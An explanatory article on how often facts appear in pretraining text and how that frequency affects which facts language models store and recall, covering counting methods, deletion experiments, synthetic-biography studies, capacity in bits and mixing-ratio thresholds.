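# How pretraining frequency affects which facts and perspectives language models keep or lose

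## What frequency means for a language model

Pretraining frequency is how often a fact, topic or view appears in the text a large language model learns from. Most of what chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, can tell a user about the world comes from that text. A few things appear in it very often, but most appear only a handful of times or once. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model is more likely to answer a trivia question correctly when more training documents bear on it. Researchers use "frequency" for several different counts, which can give different results.

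### How a model learns from text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. After "Dante was born in", a good model gives "Florence" a high probability and "Texas" or "because" very low ones. To write an answer, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

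The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. During training, the software compares each prediction with the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log₂ p(true next token)

If the model assigned the true token a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit; if it assigned one in a thousand, the loss is about 10 bits. The software then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. After training, the model predicts "Florence" after "Dante was born in" because of the combined effect of billions of these small shifts, not because it contains a table of facts that someone could look up.

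The text used for this is called the corpus. Few companies publish theirs, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes the corpus for the institute's Olmo 3 models, which have 7 or 32 billion parameters. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of their training, runs through up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages supply 76.1% of the pretraining mix, academic PDFs 13.6%, computer code 6.9%, and Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks 0.04%.

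Two shorter training stages on selected text follow, and then post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. In post-training, the model learns from example conversations, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards for correct solutions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training text for Olmo 3 at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining figure. A model has far more opportunity to learn an obscure fact in pretraining than afterwards, though post-training can still change whether the model states the fact in an answer.

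Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss on each text, so a fact stated in a million documents gets far more chances to shift them than a fact stated in three. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) add in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that the shifts from common material often overwrite the few that a rare fact produced. Developers usually measure progress by the average loss over all tokens, which barely reflects this because rare facts make up few of those tokens. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) compares a model trained with 4-bit numbers, which saves computing power, with one trained with the ordinary 16 bits. Their final losses differed by only about 0.5%, but the 4-bit model had to read texts stating an invented fact roughly 1.3 times as often to reach the same recall.

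### The long tail

Word counts in any large body of text follow a pattern known as Zipf's law. Rank the words from most to least common, and the frequency of the word at rank k is roughly

f(k) = f(1) / k^α

where f(1) is the frequency of the commonest word and the exponent α sets how steeply the curve falls. With α = 1, the second word is half as frequent as the first and the third a third as frequent. Other things that people write about fall off in the same way, some of them faster: for scholarly concepts α is about 1.23, by the estimate of Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*.

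This small difference in the exponent makes rare items much rarer. The item ranked 1,000th is 1,000 times rarer than the first when α = 1, but about 4,900 times rarer when α = 1.23. If the top concept appears in a million documents, an exponent of 1.23 puts the 1,000th concept in about 200 documents, the 10,000th in about 12, and the 65,000th in about one. Among those 65,000 concepts, the first 1,000 account for nearly nine-tenths of all mentions. The other 64,000 make up the long tail, the very many items that each appear rarely.

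Country names follow the same pattern, although there are few of them and all are well known. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the corpus of Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. A small group that includes the United States and France appears very often, while the great majority appear far less often.

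### Facts, accounts and perspectives

Counting facts requires a definition of a single fact, and most researchers in this field treat one as three parts: a subject, a relation and a value. "Dante was born in Florence" becomes (Dante, city of birth, Florence). The labels vary between papers. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, use name, attribute and value, as in (Anya Forger, birthday, 2 October 1996) for a person they invented. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) uses subject, relationship and object. The scheme separates a fact from its wording, since many sentences can state the same three parts.

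It also assumes that each subject and relation has one correct value, or an agreed set of values, but documents often disagree. Mother Teresa's 1979 Nobel Peace Prize is a settled fact, but sources differ on her date of birth. The film database IMDb gives 26 August 1910, and a website of quotations gives 27 August 1910. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Blind Men and the Elephant* to illustrate what they call an account, one of several documented answers to the same factual question. A model that replies "26 August" has made no error by their standard, but it has omitted the other documented date.

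An answer to whether she deserved the prize is a perspective, meaning a judgement or interpretation that some group of people holds. No document can settle the question, so researchers can only compare a model's answers with what various groups of people think.

Frequency is harder to measure for a disputed fact than for a simple one, and hardest for a judgement. A computer can search a corpus for a name and a date. With more work, it can count the documents that support each of two conflicting dates. But a judgement has no fixed wording, and a text may describe a view at length in order to attack it, so the number of texts that mention a view may be a poor measure of how many support it.

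### What researchers count

Even for a simple fact, at least five quantities go by the name of frequency, or stand in for it.

| Quantity | For the fact that Dante was born in Florence |
|---|---|
| Documents naming an entity | Documents that mention Dante |
| Documents naming subject and value together | Documents that mention both Dante and Florence |
| Exposures | Occasions in training on which the model reads that Dante was born in Florence |
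| Share of training text (the mixing ratio) | The percentage of all tokens that comes from, say, encyclopedias |
| Frequency proxy | Views of Dante's Wikipedia page |

The easiest way to measure frequency is to count the documents that name one entity, but this count fails for rare facts, where a good measure matters most. A famous poet can appear in many documents while a particular fact about him appears in few. Kandpal and colleagues compared single-entity counts with counts of documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. Across all their questions, the models' accuracy rose with both counts. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, single-entity counts no longer tracked accuracy at all.

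The joint count also has faults. A page about Dante's exile may name him and Florence without mentioning his birth. The count can also miss relevant passages, because writers don't always repeat a name. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) point out that an article on an American football player may call the Buffalo Bills "the team", which a search for the name will miss, or "Buffalo", which is also a city. They labelled such indirect mentions throughout English Wikipedia and trained small models on the result. The models correctly answered 7.4% of a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often occurred together.

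Exposures come closest to what training does with a fact, but they are very hard to count outside experiments in which researchers write the text themselves. They are also easy to confuse with passes through the data. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a single pass through Wikipedia might present the capital of the United States 1,000 times. In one of their datasets, each biography had 40 versions, so 1,000 exposures took only 25 passes.

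A source's share of the training text measures the source's size. A tenth of a corpus could be one biography repeated many times or millions of biographies that appear once each, so share alone does not determine how many times a model is exposed to each biography. Many exposures do not always make up for a low share. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 70 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on text that was 20% invented biographies. After about 3,000 exposures to each biography, the model could still reproduce almost none of them.

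Researchers use proxies because they often cannot obtain the other counts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* uses Wikipedia page views because identifying entities across billions of tokens takes enormous computation and the developers of models such as GPT-3 have not released their corpora. Smith and colleagues use the number of scholarly works on a topic. They concede that a topic with more papers also has more separate facts to learn, so a higher count may not mean that each fact appears more often.

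Page views track pretraining frequency fairly well overall, but poorly for the rarest entities. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the full 7.4-trillion-token Olmo 3 corpus, then compared the ranking by mentions with the ranking by page views. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement was 0.755 overall, 0.101 for the rarest entities and 0.003 for the rarest people.

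Some of that fall comes from the design. The sample combined the 200 most and the 200 least mentioned entities of each type. Comparing extremes produces a high correlation almost by itself, while sampling a narrow range lowers it. Among the most mentioned entities alone, the correlation was only 0.408. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a similarly weak correlation of 0.351 between page views and mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles, though that sample is so small that the sports network ESPN occurred in it only once. Page views do seem to reflect how familiar a name is to models. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.70 between page views and measures of this familiarity across 22 models. It is safest to assume that page views can separate famous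 entities from obscure ones but cannot rank the obscure ones. Studies that rely on page views are therefore weakest in the long tail, which is usually their subject.

### Where knowledge drops out

Rarity in the corpus is only one reason a model may fail to produce a piece of knowledge. There are at least six points at which the knowledge can be lost. A user who gets a wrong answer usually cannot tell which one caused it, but each calls for a different remedy. A bigger model will not recover what nobody digitised, and more documents may do little for a fact that the model already stores.

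1. Nobody wrote it down. Much practical skill passes from person to person. Badhe and colleagues mention diagnostic routines, legal procedures and old crafts as knowledge that texts record sparsely.

2. Nobody digitised it. A parish register or a local newspaper on paper or microfilm cannot enter a corpus. Badhe and colleagues note that some regions and communities had their historical records digitised late or unevenly, which carries an older gap in the archives over into the models.

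3. A filter removed it. The makers of Olmo 3 began with 252.6 billion crawled web documents, cut them to 38.8 billion with rules that included keeping only English text, and to 9.7 billion by removing duplicates.

4. It appeared too rarely for the model to store it. The fact was in the corpus, but its few exposures left no lasting trace in the parameters.

5. The model stores it but does not recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separate the two by experiment. To test storage, which they call encoding, they give the model the original passage up to the point where the value belongs and see whether it can supply the value. To test recall, they ask ordinary questions in several wordings and in both directions. A model may know that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and still fail when the question is which band first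 played there.

6. The model can recall it, but the answer leaves it out. Post-training can reward cautious or generic replies, and the software that picks each token often discards the least probable candidates, among which a rare but correct name may sit. The format of the question matters too. Abdallah and colleagues put questions to five models without answer options, then took those that each model had got right and offered four options, the three wrong ones all more famous than the right one. The models now chose correctly only 52% of the time. Fame may not be the main cause, since across the full set of questions one of the five, Llama-3-8B, scored about 45% whether the wrong options were famous or random. But the models had produced those answers moments earlier, so missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation for most of the failures.

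## Counting the documents behind a trivia question

Kandpal and colleagues ran one of the first large tests of how a model's knowledge depends on its training corpus. They estimated how many training documents were relevant to each question in two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and compared these counts with the accuracy of several models. They then retrained a model without some of the documents to see whether it would lose the answers.

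### How the count works

A plain search for "Florence" finds the Italian city, Florence Nightingale and Florence, Alabama. To tell them apart, the researchers used an entity linker, a program that finds names in a text and matches each one to an entry in a database of people, places and things. They ran it over five corpora: Wikipedia, OpenWebText (web pages that Reddit users had linked to), C4 (a filtered crawl of the English web), the Pile (a mix of 22 mostly English sources) and the English part of ROOTS, a multilingual collection. Processing the 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

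For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the count works as follows:

1. The linker reads the question together with its accepted answers, which are "Florence", "City of Florence" and "Italy".
2. The program picks the entity that occurs most often among the accepted answers, here Florence.
3. From the question, it picks the entity that shares the most documents with Florence, here Dante.
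4. It counts the documents that contain both.

The researchers call these the relevant documents, but many of them do not state the fact. The researchers drew 300 TriviaQA questions, picked one relevant document at random for each, and read it. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% contained something useful but not enough, such as a page that names the architect of the Chrysler Building without mentioning that it was the world's tallest brick building in 1930. The remaining 40% were no help. The paper combines the first two groups to report a precision of about 60%, but only the first group could have taught a model the answer directly. If the sample is typical, a question with 1,000 relevant documents has about 330 that answer it.

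The procedure also drops every question with a count of zero, on the grounds that the linker probably made a mistake. That is reasonable for popular trivia, but it means the results do not cover facts that a corpus really lacks.

### Accuracy rises with the count

The main tests used two families of models with public training corpora. The research group EleutherAI trained the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 20 billion parameters, on the Pile. The BLOOM models, which have 560 million to 176 billion parameters, were trained on ROOTS. Each prompt contained four sample questions with answers, followed by a new question that the model had to answer from memory. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched one on the accepted list.

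On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Its accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model scored over four times as high as the smallest, which evidently failed to learn many facts even from abundant text. Results on Natural Questions showed similar trends. *NanoKnow* (2026) found that nanochat, a more recent small model, was more than twice as accurate on questions with frequent answers as on questions with rare ones.

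Few of these questions are about very rare facts. Many TriviaQA questions are about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents in the Pile, and the researchers left out any range of counts with fewer than 500 questions. The curve therefore describes moderately rare to very common knowledge much better than facts that appear two or three times.

Adding another general web corpus would probably not fill the gaps. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents in each of the five corpora, and the correlations between the rankings ran from 0.87 to 0.97. Facts that were scarce in one corpus were generally scarce in the others, even though different teams had assembled the corpora by different methods.

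### Testing whether frequency is the cause

Questions about obscure subjects might be harder for reasons unrelated to frequency, such as bad wording or more complicated answers. To check, the researchers measured human accuracy on Natural Questions, using questions that five raters had answered with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. They scored each rater against the other four. The raters were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the pattern in models. The researchers suggest this is because questions about rare subjects tend to ask for simple facts and the Wikipedia articles on those subjects are shorter.

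This makes it unlikely that the rare questions were confusing or badly made. But it does not show that rare facts are as easy to memorise as common ones, because the raters were reading while the models were answering from memory. A direct test of whether frequency affects accuracy has to change the training corpus.

For that test, the researchers trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on C4. They then grouped TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), sampled 100 questions from each group and deleted every document relevant to any of them. This removed about 30% of C4, because well-known pairs of names occur together in many documents. They trained a second model on the rest. It did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The difference was small on questions that had few, where both models did badly.

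The result supports a causal link for common facts but provides almost no causal evidence about rare ones, because the first model could answer few of the rare questions and the second could not do much worse. The experiment also removed all the relevant documents at once, so it cannot show how much accuracy improves when the number of documents about a fact rises from 10 to 100.

The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. The researchers tried to allow for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but a generally weaker model would lose accuracy on those questions too. Comparing them with questions of similar frequency whose documents were kept would have shown how much of the drop came from the deletions.

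Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made smaller cuts and included such a comparison. They note that deleting a large part of a corpus also changes its word frequencies and mix of topics. They used OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Because they had saved copies of the models from different points in training and the exact order of the training text, they could go back to a saved copy, change the text that came next and rerun the training.

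The researchers tested facts such as "Ottawa is the capital city of Canada" and "Picasa is a product of Google", drawn from 12 relations. A model passed if it gave the right answer a higher probability than any other candidate. For each fact, the researchers found the point in training when the model first got it right and kept getting it right. In the stretch of text just before that point, they replaced every document that named both the fact's subject and its object with an unrelated one, usually of exactly the same length. This changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents, depending on the model and the stretch.

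Accuracy fell on the targeted facts but barely changed on the others. Swapping in documents that expressed the same relation about different pairs had much the same effect as swapping in unrelated documents, so the specific pair seems to matter. In the reverse experiment, the researchers moved documents with both names to an earlier point in training, and the models got more of those facts right at that point, though not all of them.

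Even after the researchers removed the shared documents, accuracy remained 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always chooses the most common answer for the relation. It dropped to the baseline only when they replaced every document that named either the subject or the object, which meant changing 17.3% to 43.7% of the text. Some of the remaining knowledge probably came from documents with both names that the model had read earlier, since the researchers edited only the latest stretch of text. Some may have come from chains of documents, in which one text connects Ottawa with Parliament Hill and another connects Parliament Hill with Canada. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, so the remaining accuracy does not measure how much a model can learn without ever seeing both names together.

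Nadkarni and colleagues also tried exam-style questions, many of which have no obvious pair of names to search for. They used keyword search to find the 1,000 documents closest to each question and its answer, then replaced those documents. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 48.3%, compared with a baseline of 25%.

The 89.8% is below 100% even though the researchers had chosen questions that the model answered correctly at that point in the original run. When they repeated the run from the same saved copy with the same text in the same order, the models got only 78% to 90% of the chosen questions right, depending on the model and the question set. The researchers attribute the difference to tiny variations in how the hardware divides up the calculations. At this early stage of training, chance partly decides which facts a model can produce,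 even when each fact's frequency is unchanged between runs.

### What frequency changes inside the model

Frequency also affects the form in which a model holds a relation, such as the one between countries and their capitals. As a model reads, it represents each word by a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, and revises it layer by layer. Let s be the vector for "France" partway through the model and o the vector near the output that produces "Paris". The relation has a linear representation if a single matrix W and a single vector b turn subjects into objects for all its pairs:

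o ≈ Ws + b

The same W and b must also map Japan to Tokyo and Peru to Lima. If they do, the model can handle capitals with one simple rule.

A good fit does not prove that the model uses such a rule, so researchers also use the map in reverse. They calculate how the vector for France must change for the map to produce Tokyo, make that change inside the model and see whether its answer becomes "Tokyo". The causality score is the share of these edits that succeed.

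This score rises with how often the subjects and objects of a relation occur together in the corpus. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it averages above 0.9 once pairs occur together about 1,097 times. The threshold is 1,998 for OLMo-7B and more than twice that, 4,447, for the smaller OLMo-1B. The link between frequency and linear form holds throughout pretraining, though some relations also become linear below these counts.

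These figures describe whole relations, so they are not minimum requirements for learning a single fact. A model can know one fact without having a neat rule for all facts of its kind. The largest BLOOM model answered a quarter of the questions that had about 10 relevant documents. The evidence is also correlational, and relations with common pairs may be simpler in other respects. Still, it suggests that repetition can change how a model organises related facts, as well as making each one more likely to be remembered.

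### Why counting names is not counting facts

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) found no clear link between frequency and a measure of reliance on memory. The researchers took the introductions of 100 documents, mostly on famous topics such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They also made ten versions of every document with invented names, dates and numbers in place of the real ones. The models received the document with instructions to use nothing else, so the real and invented versions should have been equally easy.

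Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, scored 80.9% on the real documents and 75.6% on the invented ones. The other eight models in the test also did worse on the invented ones. If repetition in the training corpus helps a model handle familiar material, the drop should be largest for documents whose names appear often in that corpus. To test this on the Olmo model, the researchers averaged the corpus counts of the names in each document and compared the average with the size of the drop. The prediction implies a positive correlation, but the result was −0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.03, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

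This is weak evidence against a link between frequency and recall, because the questions did not test recall. Except for trick questions with no answer, every question had an answer that was stated in the document or could be worked out from it. When the Olmo model got a reasoning question about an invented document wrong, it gave the real-world answer only about 1% of the time. Nearly all the topics were also famous, and such a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. Tighidet and colleagues say the result does not rule out an influence of training exposure.

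Averages can also mislead, because a few names are vastly more common than the rest and one of them can determine the average for a whole document. Suppose a page mentions the United States, which occurs 100 million times in some corpus, and nine engineers who occur 100 times each. The page's average is about 10 million, although nearly all of its content is obscure. Even a page whose names are all common may connect them in ways that few other texts do.

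Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that mention both the subject and object of a fact, because earlier evidence showed that such documents often state the fact too. They argue that counts of a single name appear to work because common names occur alongside other names more often. That would explain why single-name counts fail for questions where very few documents contain both names.

A test on capital cities appears to show the opposite. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression and perturbation* (2026) examined which of 78 capitals a model can still name after compression, which shrinks a model at some cost to its abilities. How often the capital's name occurred in a public corpus predicted survival best, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.78. Counts of country and capital together had correlations of 0.34 to 0.55. Counts of the exact phrase "capital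 of [country] is [capital]", which come closest to counting statements of the fact, were no better as predictors, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.53.

Several factors may reconcile this with the trivia results. The test measured which facts survive damage to a model, not which ones it learns. Damaged models also tend to fall back on common words, which could make frequent capitals appear to survive better than they do. The paired counts also contained errors. The search index returned no documents for Italy with Rome or for Bulgaria with Sofia, although each capital occurs millions of times. Counting the exact phrase misses every other wording of the same fact, such as "Rome, the Italian capital". Pair counts are still the better choice for rare facts.

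### The forecast of enormous models

Kandpal and colleagues also asked how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions well. They took the Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models against the logarithm of their size. The points lay almost on a straight line (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit):

accuracy ≈ a × log₁₀(N) + b

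Here N is the number of parameters, and a is the gain in accuracy for each tenfold increase in size. The researchers extended the line until it reached the accuracy of human raters or of a strong question-answering system. The paper's introduction puts the required size at one quadrillion parameters (10¹⁵), but a later section puts it at more than one quintillion (10¹⁸).

The paper does not explain the difference. Its appendix includes similar fits for other models and question sets, which give different sizes, so the smaller number may come from one of those. Such forecasts are very sensitive to the slope. A model that is 40 points short of its target needs to be 10,000 times larger if each tenfold increase in size adds 10 points, but nearly 5 million times larger if each adds 6. The paper's two figures differ by about as much, at roughly 5,700 and 5.7 million times the size of the largest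 BLOOM model.

Both figures also lie far outside the data. The largest BLOOM model is about 300 times the size of the smallest, so a close fit over that range is weak evidence about models thousands or millions of times larger. The targets were also demanding, because the human raters had the relevant text in front of them and the question-answering system could look up documents, while the language models had to answer from memory. The forecast also depends on training methods staying the same. The models in the study had made only about one pass through their data, and the researchers suggest that more passes over a smaller corpus might help models memorize more facts. They considered retrieval more promising than larger models, since it raised accuracy most on the rare questions.

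The straight line has held up better than the two numbers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters and found that accuracy on factual questions of varying obscurity still rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. But even a model at the top of that range could not reliably identify the work of little-cited computer scientists.

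## Training on invented people to count exposures

Kandpal and colleagues could count the documents that named Dante and Florence together, but they could not tell how often a model had read where Dante was born. Researchers can get an exact count by inventing the people. They draw names and personal details at random, turn them into biographies and decide how often each biography appears in the training text. No other document mentions these people, so the researchers know how many times the model sees each fact. Because the details are random, the model also cannot infer them from a person's name, as it might guess an Italian birthplace from an Italian name.

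### One biography and its score

One of the people Gu and colleagues invented is Gracie Tessa Howell, born in St. Louis on 9 August 1992. She has a degree in robotics from Santa Clara University and works at Truist Financial. Her name is one of 160 million combinations of first, middle and last names. Each time her biography comes up in training, a program writes one sentence for each of these five details, using one of five wordings, and shuffles the order of the sentences.

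After training, the researchers give the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and take the most probable token at each step. The answer counts as correct only if it is exactly "St. Louis, MO". They average the results over all people, details and wordings. Random guessing would score 0.44%, since there are 200 possible cities, 100 degree subjects and 33,600 birth dates. The test uses the same wordings as the training text, so it is a better measure of whether the model has stored a fact than of whether it could answer an ordinary question about that fact.

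### Measuring knowledge in bits

A percentage treats a birth date and a degree subject as equal, although the date is much harder to guess. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore measure knowledge in bits. Picking one value out of D equally likely ones takes log₂ D bits, so a coin toss is worth 1 bit and a choice among eight cities is worth 3. Their own invented people have these details:

| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
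|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Degree subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

A model can also store part of a fact. If it gives the true birth city a probability of one quarter, its loss on the city is 2 bits. The loss would be 7.64 bits if the model had stored nothing about where the person was born, so it has stored the difference, 5.64 bits.

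Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on only such biographies, covering between 10,000 and 10 million people. They divided the number of bits each model had stored by its number of parameters. With 1,000 exposures to each person, the best ratio was about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of model sizes and designs, and no model exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, the best ratio was about 1 bit per parameter.

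For a million people, the details and names together hold about 55 million bits. A model would need about 27 million parameters to store them after 1,000 exposures and about 55 million after 100. A tenfold cut in exposures therefore only halves how much each parameter can store, as long as the model has nothing else to learn.

By this measure, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain combined. Storing that much would require about 1,000 exposures to every fact and leave no room for anything else. The figure of 2 bits per parameter is not final, and Li also cites a later estimate of about 3.6 by Morris and colleagues. Lu and colleagues were less optimistic, estimating that memorising Wikidata, a large database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters. But *How Much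 Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) notes that they based this estimate on 50 to 200 passes through the data, while recall in their own tests kept improving up to 1,000 passes.

### Adding junk

Real training text contains much useless information, such as the serial numbers of random products. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mixture in which one token in eight came from the useful biographies. The other seven tokens came from biographies of 100 million other invented people, so many that the models had almost no chance to learn any of them.

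With 100 exposures to each useful biography, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they had without the junk. More exposures narrowed the gap. With junk, the models stored a third as much after 300 exposures as they had after 100 exposures without it, and about 77% as much after 1,000. At 1,000 exposures, they stored about 0.8 bits per parameter with junk and 2 bits without it.

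When the junk still made up seven-eighths of the training text but described only 1,000 people over and over, the models learned the useful biographies as well as if the junk had not been there, so the amount of junk alone did not cause the damage. This is probably because a model soon learns the 1,000 people, after which their biographies produce little training loss and hardly change the parameters. Adding a label at the start of each useful text also reduced the twentyfold drop to a twofold one.

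This junk is an extreme case because it consists of random details with almost no pattern to learn. Real web pages are full of grammar, common phrases and common knowledge, and learning these improves a model's predictions on all kinds of text. Real pages therefore waste less of a model's capacity than random biographies do, but they also compete more strongly for it.

### Sharp thresholds in real web text

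Gu and colleagues mixed their biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. They first kept the mixing ratio fixed and trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens each. The smaller models scored close to zero on the biographies. Accuracy rose sharply to more than 60% above a certain model size, which was smaller when biographies made up more of the text.

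Changing the mixing ratio at a fixed size had a similar effect. These are the average scores over three runs of a model with 70 million parameters, trained on text that included biographies of 320,000 people:

| Biographies' share of the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

At a share of 20%, the model did no better than guessing. For a model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many people, accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and then reached 80% at a share of 40%.

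When all runs have the same length, a larger share also means more exposures, so the table alone doesn't show which of the two matters. In another set of runs, the researchers separated them by training longer at lower shares, so that each model made the same number of passes through the biographies, about 400 by the paper's figures. The score still fell, from 87% when biographies made up 80% of the text to 40% at a 40% share and 0.5% at a 20% share.

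Longer training did not help either. The researchers extended training on the 20% mixture to 512 billion tokens, which gave the 70-million-parameter model about 3,000 exposures to each person, yet it still learned almost nothing about them. At shares above 40%, halving the share roughly doubled the training needed to reach a given accuracy, as expected if only the number of exposures mattered. Below 40%, the training needed grew much faster, and at 25% it was more than twice what even an exponential curve had predicted.

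The model had enough capacity for the biographies. The details of 320,000 people come to about 15 million bits, roughly a tenth of what 70 million parameters could hold at 2 bits each, and the model learned most of them when the biographies made up 80% of the text. When they made up 20%, it used that capacity for something else.

### Why a model can pass over a rare source

Gu and colleagues start their explanation from the fact that training reduces the average loss over all tokens. An ideal model with a capacity of M bits would use those bits to make this average as low as possible. Let r be the biographies' share of the text and p be how often a particular fact appears within the biographies.

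1. Storing one bit of a fact saves one bit of loss each time the fact comes up. In the whole corpus this happens with frequency r × p, so the average saving is rp. All the facts are equally common, so each further bit saves the same amount until the model has stored them all.

2. Web text is different. The first bits of capacity go to grammar and common words and save a lot, while later ones go to rarer patterns and save less. Experiments suggest that the loss on web text falls roughly as C + A/M^α, where C, A and α are constants. One more bit of capacity then saves (1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1), which shrinks as M grows.

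3. The average loss is lowest if each bit goes where it saves most. The model should therefore use its capacity on web text until the next bit would save less than rp there. Only then should it start on the biographies.

4. The critical size is the point at which the two savings are equal:

(1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1) = rp

For a rare source, 1 − r is close to 1, and the equation gives the critical mixing ratio as a power law:

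critical r ∝ 1 / (p × M^(α+1))

A toy example with made-up numbers shows how abrupt the change can be. Suppose capacity comes in blocks. The first block spent on web text saves 100 units of loss per thousand web tokens, the second 100/2² and the tenth 100/10². Storing all the biographies takes three blocks, and each saves 10 units per thousand biography tokens. Multiplying each saving by the source's share of the text gives its effect on the average loss:

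| Use of the next block | 10% biographies | 20% biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 1st block of web text | 90 | 80 |
| 6th block of web text | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 7th block of web text | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 9th block of web text | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 10th block of web text | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Any block of biographies | 1.0 | 2.0 |

When biographies are 10% of the text, each of the first nine blocks reduces the loss more when used for web text, so a nine-block model learns no biographies. A twelve-block model learns all of them. When biographies are 20% of the text, this change happens between six and nine blocks. More training doesn't help a model below the threshold, because it changes neither r nor p. Increasing p does help, so discarding some of the people in a rare source can raise the number of facts a model learns.

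The change is sudden because all the invented people are equally common and cross the threshold together. In a real corpus, facts differ in frequency and therefore in threshold. Accuracy on a mixed set of questions can rise gradually, as it did in the trivia tests, even if each fact has a sharp threshold.

To test the power law, Gu and colleagues varied the frequency of 10,000 biographies that together made up 1% of the text. For each model size M, they looked for the frequency at which accuracy fell below 80%. The argument implies that this threshold falls as 1/M^(α+1), and the loss on web text gave a predicted exponent of 1.283. The measured exponent was 1.152, so a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare, compared with the predicted 19. For real facts, they used Wikipedia page views in place of frequency. The threshold also fell as a power of model size in the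 Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, though at different rates. This is weaker support because page views are a poor guide to how often the rarest facts appear.

The argument doesn't explain Allen-Zhu and Li's junk result, although the two look alike. Each useful person came up far more often than each junk person, so an ideal model would have stored the useful ones first. The junk seems to have slowed learning instead, which fits the gap shrinking as training went on, but Gu and colleagues' model still scored near zero after 3,000 exposures.

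### Forgetting between exposures

Besides limited capacity, further training works against a rare fact, because the other text a model trains on after each exposure changes the same parameters again. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed pretraining of partly trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the original text, but inserted passages about invented subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. After every parameter update, they measured the probability the model gave to key phrases about these subjects.

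An exposure raised the probability almost at once. It then sank as the model read other things, but not all the way back at first. When the next exposure came 100 steps later, it added to what was left, and over ten exposures the gains built up. If R is the fraction of the gain that remains t steps after the peak, the decline roughly follows

R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a × log(t₂/t₁)

where a larger a means faster forgetting. The model loses as much between steps 1,000 and 2,000 as between steps 100 and 200. For the 7-billion-parameter model midway through pretraining, a was about 0.25 when the passage was the same each time and 0.21 when the wording changed. Exact copies produced bigger gains at first, but by the end of the test the two methods had reached about the same level.

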